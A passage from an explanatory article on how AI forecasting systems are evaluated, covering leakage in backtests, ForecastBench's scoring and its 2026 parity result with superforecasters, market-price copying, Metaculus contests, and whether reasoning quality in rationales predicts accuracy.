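Extra filtering helps, but *OracleProto* (2026) describes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter, of which 1.37% still leaked. At that rate, a system that reads 50 results per question would see at least one leak on about half of its questions if the leaks were spread evenly. Filters also can't correct the ranking of results, because the search engine uses later information to rank even old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results gave prominence to the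 city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

### What the model remembers

The third route is the model's own memory. Developers publish a training cutoff for most models to warn users that later information may be missing, but it doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing after that date. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, yet when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It might have guessed the date, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, but using it leaves an even shorter period from which to draw questions. *WorldReasoner*'s 2026 analysis of cutoffs also reports that including questions that were already open before the cutoff can substantially overstate the ability of recent models.

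A common check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check doesn't work. They applied it to five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an answer. Four failed because they did better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about the months close to its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish this knowledge from leakage, however many questions there are.

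They also worked out how much a partial memory is worth. Let b be the Brier score of the model's honest forecast, and let w be the fraction of the distance to the true answer that the leaked information moves it. The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error, so the score becomes (1 − w)²b, an improvement of

b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast is 30% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the answer, to 65%, the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.12. The score falls most on surprising outcomes, where the honest forecast would have scored worst, so the average share of contaminated questions does not reliably show how much contamination distorts the results.

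Zhang and Stadie use outside information to measure leakage in two ways. One is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, assuming that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. The other is to take the tested model's change in score over the same period and subtract the change for a second model that can't have seen the answers. If this gives an estimate for all the exposed questions, the evaluator adds it to the Brier score, so a measured 0.15 with an estimated inflation of 0.02 becomes 0.17.

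They tested the methods on two copies of one model. Both copies trained on the same news-style documents about 988 questions, but only one copy's documents included the outcomes. Sixteen documents about a question improved the Brier score of the copy trained with outcomes by about 0.04. The jump method found the planted leak at the right date, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so this copy had also learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts on later questions worse and the jump bigger.

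Among leading commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff, though only 60 questions fell on one side of that cutoff. The other models' results were not significant, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.11. Researchers can use an adjustment this coarse to identify a badly contaminated backtest, but not to rank models whose scores are close. In Bosse and colleagues' study, for example, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.015.

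### Live tests and recorded evidence

Live tests avoid these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, works this way. However, researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and live tests are hard to repeat. Each system usually searches for its own evidence, so a better score may come from finding better evidence or from judging it better, and nobody can later give another model the same evidence.

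As a compromise, Tao and colleagues' ForecastGym records search results from four commercial services every two days for open questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Once the questions resolve, models forecast from these recordings in chronological order, without access to the live web. The first batch had 150 questions and about 131,000 search results.

The recordings let researchers change one part of a system at a time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the forecaster, switching the search service changed the final Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four main models tested on the same evidence differed by 0.027. An ordinary live ranking of models could therefore partly reflect differences in their search tools.

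Recordings keep later information out of the search results, but a model trained after the events may have learned the outcomes in training. Tao and colleagues therefore rank models only on batches that opened after the models' release, so each new generation of models needs new recordings and another wait. A recorded test also can't show what a system would have found with its own searches.

### Replaying a simulated world

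A simulated world has no news coverage for a model to remember. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations, here all run by computer players, found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The forecaster receives a report of each game's state at turn 60, with tables, event histories and maps, and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. One question is whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. A matching question is how many cities it will have then, and the forecaster answers with five points of a probability distribution, which are scored with CRPS. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses such pairs to study forecasts of extreme outcomes.

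The answers are available immediately because the computer can play the remaining turns in advance. As a check, the models also answer questions about turn 60 itself. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely made almost no mistakes on these, so their errors about later turns probably don't come from misreading the report. Their average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270.

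The main attraction is that researchers can change one thing and see what follows. They copy the saved game, switch a civilization's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, and let the game continue. Forecasters are told of the change and predict its effects. In the real world, nobody can check such a forecast directly because only one version of history happens. Luck can still affect the result of a single replay, along with the change itself. Lee and colleagues suggest playing each starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs. This would also remove much of the noise that comes from scoring against single outcomes.

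It is unclear how well the game measures real forecasting ability. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores on the game's yes-or-no questions and on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43. The correlation with an index of general AI capability was slightly higher, at 0.48, so the game may measure general ability as much as forecasting. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions also come from just 11 games, and one unexpected war could determine the answers to dozens of them. The computer players follow fixed rules, unlike a government or a union that adapts to its opponents. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which describes another Freeciv benchmark, warns that good results there do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

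### Which questions get asked

Even a test with no leakage measures only how well a system answers the kinds of questions on that test. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions. Some came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the benchmark generated the rest from datasets.

| Topic | Markets and platforms | Datasets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 133 | 3,220 | 3,353 |
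| Economics and business | 224 | 675 | 899 |
| Sports | 551 | 137 | 688 |
| Politics and governance | 335 | 0 | 335 |
| Healthcare and biology | 82 | 215 | 297 |
| Science and technology | 258 | 1 | 259 |
| Arts and recreation | 117 | 0 | 117 |
| Environment and energy | 46 | 52 | 98 |
| Other | 281 | 75 | 356 |

Half of the questions come from a single database of armed conflicts, and each of those follows one of two templates. A typical one asks whether a country will have more events of some type, such as riots, in the next month than its monthly average over the past year. A system can do well on these by extrapolating from past counts. That skill is useful, but it is little evidence that the system can judge whether a ceasefire will hold. ForecastBench averages its market and dataset scores with equal weight, which reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

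Automated question writing offers more variety. Bosse and colleagues had research agents draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and other texts. Other agents kept those that looked interesting, unambiguous and possible for an agent to resolve, and a last step removed duplicates, leaving 1,499. Because the agents wrote the questions before the events happened, the outcomes could not influence which questions they chose.

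The questions were fairly good. From a hand-checked sample of 100, the team estimated that 3.9% of the questions had to be annulled (plausible range 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters judged another sample of 149 more harshly, accepting 75%, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The mix of topics still reflects the news and the filters. Regulatory and policy actions made up 22.5% of the set, and elections 1.9%. Many questions were about whether a large institution would do something within three months of announcing it. The answer was almost always "no", so a system could score well on those questions just by learning that large institutions act slowly. The agents also had trouble using databases that require filling in a form. Keeping only questions that an agent predicts it can resolve probably favours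 events that are easy to look up, which may not be the events a client needs forecast.

### Conditional, causal and long-range forecasts

Someone choosing a policy usually wants a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that the forecast itself may influence which condition comes about, for example if voters read it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

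A causal forecast is harder still to test. The Democrats might win because the economy is already in trouble, so a recession could be more likely after a Democratic win even if their policies do nothing to cause it. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible solution in which AI systems forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors would give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but feasible for a machine. This removes only the influence of factors that someone thought to include, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the losing party had won. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Freeciv allows a direct test, though only for causes and effects inside the game.

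Long-range forecasts are hard to test because their answers arrive too late. ForecastGym's questions close within two weeks, and those used by Bosse and colleagues resolved within about three months. Backtests could in principle cover longer periods, but the usable window shrinks as models' training cutoffs move closer to their release dates. A model that forecasts well over three months may not do so over ten years, because new technologies or institutions can make past frequencies a poor guide.

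### Checking whether forecasts agree with one another

Evaluators can find some errors before the outcome is known, because related probabilities must be consistent with each other. If a system gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of those forecasts is wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure such contradictions by the profit that someone could make by betting against them. In one case, a model forecast the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations:

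- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to 78.33%, while the third's is 81.67%. Suppose each forecast is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the return falls in that range. A trader could buy the first two tickets for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and the trader keeps 3.34 cents. Andrews and Sarkar divide this by the three $1 stakes, which gives a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

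*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules of this kind, some of which cover conditional forecasts. For example, a system that gives A a 40% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens, must give a 20% chance to both happening. The checks also work on distant events, and the team released 3,000 of them for questions that resolve in 2028.

Passing the checks doesn't make a forecast accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) states formally that coherence requires forecasts to fit some set of probabilities, which need not be the ones that govern events.

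More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models on both qualities and found a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings, though some of the models may have seen the test's stock returns in training. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also found a correlation, which was above 0.9 for some consistency rules but weak for others. These correlations could simply mean that more capable models are better at both. When the same team adjusted a system's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and no more accurate.

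In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They had GPT-5.1 forecast groups of related questions, then trained a second model to read the rationales and revise the probabilities together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82–90%. Without the rationales, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A purely mathematical correction removed every contradiction and improved the score by 2.8%, while a language model not trained for the task also removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. The system searched for news with a date filter, however, so some of the gain in accuracy might come from making better use of information that leaked through the filter.

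## Comparing AI with human forecasters and market prices

Even on a test with no leakage and a sensible mix of questions, whether a Brier score of, say, 0.11 is good depends on how accurate the available alternatives are. Skill is accuracy beyond that of a stated reference, such as a base rate, a crowd, a panel of experts or a market price. The choice of reference often determines whether an AI is judged skilled.

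Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system on past questions from ForecastBench, where its Brier score of 0.108 was level with the superforecasters' 0.111. They also found that it was slightly less accurate than the market price on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecasts when the two are averaged, because they make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 80% and 60%, for a mean Brier score of 0.10, and a system gave them 50% and 90%, for a worse score of 0.13. Averaging the forecasts gives 65% and 75%, which scores about 0.093, better than either. A client who can already see a market price needs to know how much the system adds to it, while a client without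 one, like the importer waiting on the dock strike, needs to know how accurate the system is by itself.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms ("market questions") and 250 generated from datasets ("dataset questions"). For each market question, entrants receive the platform's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, or its crowd forecast from that day if the platform has no betting.

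ForecastBench compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. AI systems have answered other questions since, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traces this calculation through the benchmark's public code. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the analysis uses public data and explains how to recompute its figures.

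For market questions, the benchmark measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due:

adjusted score = entrant's Brier score − market's Brier score

The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, and the market scored 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. A negative adjusted score means the entrant was more accurate than the market. Dataset questions have no price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how entrants scored on them, accounting for each entrant's overall skill. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the adjustment in simulations, where rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

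The leaderboard then converts the result to a scale on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced this scale, the Brier Index, in March 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect foresight scores 100, and saying 50% every time scores 50. To apply the formula to market questions, the benchmark first adds back C, the market's average Brier score on all the market questions in the pool. In August 2026 C was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' index was 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)), or 75.6. This is the score a forecaster would get by giving 75.6% to everything that happens and 24.4% to everything that doesn't, not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right.

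Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is an improper scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and published a correction. The leaderboard's order is unaffected, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

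A larger practical problem is that C changes as questions enter the pool and resolve. Between April and August 2026 it rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though they had made no new forecasts. Anyone comparing two index values should therefore take them from the same day.

### The July 2026 parity result

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that expert forecasters beat the best model on a shared set of 200 questions (p < 0.001). In March 2026, superforecasters still led by 70.6 to 67.9 on the overall index. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

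The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* four months later. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute called all four entries statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

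A high p-value means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they may also be compatible with a real gap. To show that two forecasters are equally good, an evaluator must name the largest gap that doesn't matter and show that the true gap is smaller. That is difficult when the human forecasts cover 57 resolved market questions. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted market score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, which corresponds to an index of about 73 to 80.

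Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly depend on looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits language models. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

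The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the statistical link between those forecasts and today's questions weakens with time, and that rankings may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the institute considers the results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, though outsiders can check much of its argument.

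Its main criticism is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. Today's superforecasters may be better, partly because they can use AI for research. Market prices may also have become more accurate since 2024. If so, an AI system now has to forecast better than the superforecasters did to earn the same adjusted score, which makes the comparison unfair to the AI. Nobody has measured either effect. Dominus did check whether the superforecasters had an easier mix of questions, since entrants tend to do better against the market when its price is close to 50%. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

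Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, with an average of about eight people on each. A basic paid project uses at least 16 people, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench therefore doesn't test the service that Good Judgment sells. It also doesn't test lone forecasters, because its human score is the group's median forecast, which is typically more accurate than any one member's. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained, conversely, that the benchmark was unfair to AI because it compared a single model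 with a crowd. That complaint applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

The choice of questions is a third point of dispute. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment considers these to be effectively dataset questions, unlike the geopolitical problems its clients bring. That limits how far the result applies to such problems, but it favours the AI systems only if they are better at sport and weather than at geopolitics. The published question templates are a clearer source of unfairness, because the superforecasters saw the dataset questions for the first time in 2024 and developers have since been able to tune their systems to them.

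The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but it appears not to have published results by early December. Good Judgment has said that repeating the old design would only produce another comparison that goes out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates and questions nominated by decision makers.

### The score for repeating the market price

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that some systems may be copying market prices. The institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Since markets are fairly accurate, a system with no forecasting ability can earn a respectable score by copying them.

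Dominus calculated the index score an entrant would get by copying the displayed price. The copier falls slightly short of the market because the displayed price is ten days older than the one used to measure difficulty. On 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, a difference of 0.0076. The copier's index is therefore 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)), or 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

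| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The displayed price, copied | 70.93 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Cassi and the superforecasters are well above the line, but 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries are on or below it. A score of 68 out of 100 might impress a buyer who saw only that score, even though the system's forecasts were less accurate than a number given in its prompt.

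The second and third rows come from models that ForecastBench runs twice on the same questions, once without the market price and once with it. They barely beat a forecaster who always says 50% when they don't have the price. Seeing it raises their scores by about 16 points, but they would score higher still if they repeated the price unchanged. These models have none of the research tools that specialised systems use, so their score of 51.5 is weak evidence of how Cassi would do without a price. Nobody has published a comparison of outside entries with and without the price, although it is the one that matters most to a client whose question has no market.

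Dominus says that a forecast close to the market price isn't proof of copying. In one of the top 30 entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but half of all the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any two competent forecasters will nearly agree. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

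### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually, including many that aren't on the public leaderboard. For each entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score might vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

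The correction is needed because a few forecasters out of hundreds will look good by chance. A forecaster only as good as the market has a 2.5% chance of a 95% interval that lies entirely on the side of beating the market. Before any correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might have been level with it. By chance alone, about two of those 90 would look better than the market, and two did: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

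Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/527, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls under its limit. The best entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to be accepted alone, and Cassi's is about forty times that. So many losing entries had tiny p-values that the procedure accepted results up to position 442, where the limit is 0.042. That is looser than the 2.5% used before the correction, which would explain why the count rose slightly, from 437 to 442.

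Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks before. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark before anyone knew their scores. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it was already at the top of this leaderboard, since the leader of a field of hundreds has usually benefited from luck as well as skill.

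Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but an adjusted score of zero corresponds to the newer price from the day forecasts were due. An entry that copied the displayed price would do worse than the newer price on average, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts. The stricter standard is fair for systems with web access, because they could have looked up the newer price.

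*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, measures how much information a model's forecasts add to the market price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, they added almost none, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though the data cover only one human round. The result concerns frontier models in general, but Alur and colleagues' success in combining their system with market prices suggests that a specialised system can add information.

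### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. It used a backtest that began in November 2024, with controls to keep later knowledge out. According to Good Judgment's summary of the article, the AI system matched the market. The system's rationales suggest that this was because it started from market prices and changed them little. Before the September 2025 decision, it started from Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. Before the April 2026 decision, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

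A Financial Times analysis, reported in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024–2025. In September 2025, the superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates.

This is limited evidence that people can improve on a very liquid market. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so the AI test covers little more than a dozen decisions. On the September cut, a forecast of 100% had a Brier score of 0 and one of 93% had a score of 0.005, a tiny difference. If the Federal Reserve had left rates unchanged, the superforecasters' 100% forecast would have received an infinitely bad log score. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers cannot avoid following the market when it overreacts.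 That may be true of this system, but a developer could test what it forecasts without the market data.

### Metaculus's professionals against bots

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid several of the problems with ForecastBench's human baseline. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with excellent records on Metaculus answered 99 of the bots' questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that performed best on the other questions, so that the selection would not favour bots that had been lucky on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

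The head-to-head score for an event that happens is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability), so zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

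The bots would score −20 if they gave 49% to events that happened while the Pros gave 60%, and −1.25 if they gave 59.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935 for the difference. In July, Good Judgment had said that Metaculus's Pros led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, but the 2026 results no longer support that.

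These are the best recent comparisons with strong human forecasters, although 99 questions are too few to rule out a modest gap. The 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the average was close to even because many of the bots' wins were larger. Bots did better on numerical questions and worse on the other types, but Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to trust.

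Human forecasters do better against bots when compared individually rather than as teams. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Luck affects individual rankings more than team averages, but a client who plans to buy one bot shouldn't assume that it will match a team of ten. Adding more bots to a team doesn't always help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

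### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

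The win shows that a cheap bot can outperform a large field of keen human forecasters in a live contest. It is weaker evidence about how bots compare with the best human forecasters, because anyone can enter and the strongest may not have. The Cup also awards the most points to those who stay closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that checks the news every day may gain from diligence as well as judgement. The result covers only questions that resolve within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, described such results as more like exhibition matches than stringent head-to-head contests.

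The Economist also reported trading profits, which test forecasts directly against market prices. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi had grown by 6% since June, and one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it has the same weakness as Cassi's place at the top of the leaderboard. Among many traders, a few will do extremely well by luck, and journalists write about those. The 6% gain over one summer could also easily be chance.

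By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* took it as established that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Even if that is right, comparing people with machines would not reveal mistakes they share. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2026 at 5%, and AI later solved one. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this case alone proves little. But Astral Codex Ten reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. A system that matched the superforecasters on those questions would have had no skill relative to them and been wrong in the same direction.

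## Whether a well-reasoned forecast is a more accurate one

A track record takes months to build. A client who receives a forecast from an unfamiliar system usually has only a probability and a rationale, and will probably trust the probability more if the rationale seems sound. That trust is justified only to the extent that well-reasoned forecasts are more accurate.

### Right answers and good reasons

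Suppose two systems both give an 80% chance that a dock strike over automation will end within the month. One found ten earlier strikes over automation, eight of which ended within a month. The other relied on three strikes at the same port, all about pay.

| | The strike ends | The strike continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** (ten comparable strikes) | Right for good reasons; Brier score 0.04 | Unlucky, as a sound 80% forecast will be one time in five; Brier score 0.64 |
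| **Unsound reasoning** (three pay strikes) | Right by luck; Brier score 0.04 | Wrong, and a careful reader could have seen the weakness beforehand; Brier score 0.64 |

The two rows have the same scores because a Brier score depends only on the probability and the outcome. A system that habitually chooses poor comparisons should eventually prove less accurate, but this can take a long time to show on yes-or-no questions, where even a guess is often right. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that a model trained on such simple outcomes can earn rewards without learning to reason properly.

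### Sixty signs of good reasoning

The largest test of the link between reasoning and accuracy uses human forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters answered questions such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. The study kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 forecasts, half of which had rationales of 35 words or fewer.

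The team described sixty reasoning patterns and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, means using past cases or data to inform the forecast, and "Gut Based" means relying on instinct without citing evidence. GPT-4o then scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern, which cost about $400 in total. A regression combined these scores into one composite score, weighted to predict accuracy.

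A forecast's accuracy was how far its Brier score beat that of the local crowd, usually the median of the 11 forecasts before it. A forecaster's accuracy was their average performance over a season relative to others on the same questions. The composite correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for individual forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. Older text-analysis software, which relies on features such as counts of certain types of words, reached 0.06 and 0.39.

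Of the 36 patterns clearly linked to forecasters' accuracy, 34 were linked in the direction the team had predicted. Better forecasters tended to cite facts, pay attention to timing and give probabilities that matched their reasons. Weaker ones tended to oversimplify, look only for confirming evidence or claim to be nearly certain. The team had also expected "Wallowing in Uncertainty" to be a bad sign, but it was associated with slightly better accuracy.

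GPT-4o's training data probably included the outcomes of many of these events, so it might have given higher ratings to rationales that led to the right answer. To check this, the team applied the same weights to a separate study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The correlations were only a little lower, at 0.16 and 0.46.

### What a correlation of 0.19 means

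Of two randomly chosen forecasts, the one with the higher composite score will be more accurate about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two forecasters and a correlation of 0.51, the figure is about 67%. Both figures are approximate because they come from the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, which assumes that scores and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution.

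The figure for single forecasts is low partly because outcomes involve luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the crowd says 60%. A good forecaster says 70% and a poor one says 50%.

| | Good forecaster's lead over the crowd | Poor forecaster's lead over the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens (70%) | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| It does not happen (30%) | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.01 | −0.03 |

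The good forecaster is better by 0.04 on average, but luck typically moves a single result by about 0.09. Even if a reader could always tell from the rationale which of the two had written it, the reader's verdicts across many such events would have a correlation of only 0.21 with the results of single forecasts. With ten independent questions per forecaster, the correlation with average results would rise to 0.57. Real forecasters often differ by more than these two, so the maximum correlation in the tournament was probably higher, but it was well below 1.

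Luck matters less when an AI agent carries out a task with a checkable result. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.47 between the quality of an agent's process and its success on such tasks. It also describes a "lucky pass", in which an agent got the right result despite long detours.

Luck is only one reason the correlation is higher per forecaster. The season-long measure also rewards people who keep their forecasts up to date, while the measure for single forecasts ignores updates. Diligent people may both write careful rationales and check the news.

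A track record is still the better guide to a forecaster, so rationales are most useful when a forecaster is new. When Karvetski and colleagues followed people from one season to the next, past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70 with current accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the composite. For single forecasts, however, the composite did slightly better than past accuracy (0.16 against 0.13).

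Rationale scores are also better for finding bad forecasts than for finding the best ones. The team sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group were worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 in the third-lowest group. Accuracy improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern for forecasters was similar but less extreme. A buyer could reasonably use such a score to reject a system with careless rationales, but not to choose between two systems with good ones.

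### What human raters reward

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of the rationales from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the composite on 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings. The 2025 study also included human ratings.

| Correlation with accuracy | Composite | Human ratings |
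|---|---|---|
| Tournament, per forecast | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, per forecaster | 0.50 | 0.40 |
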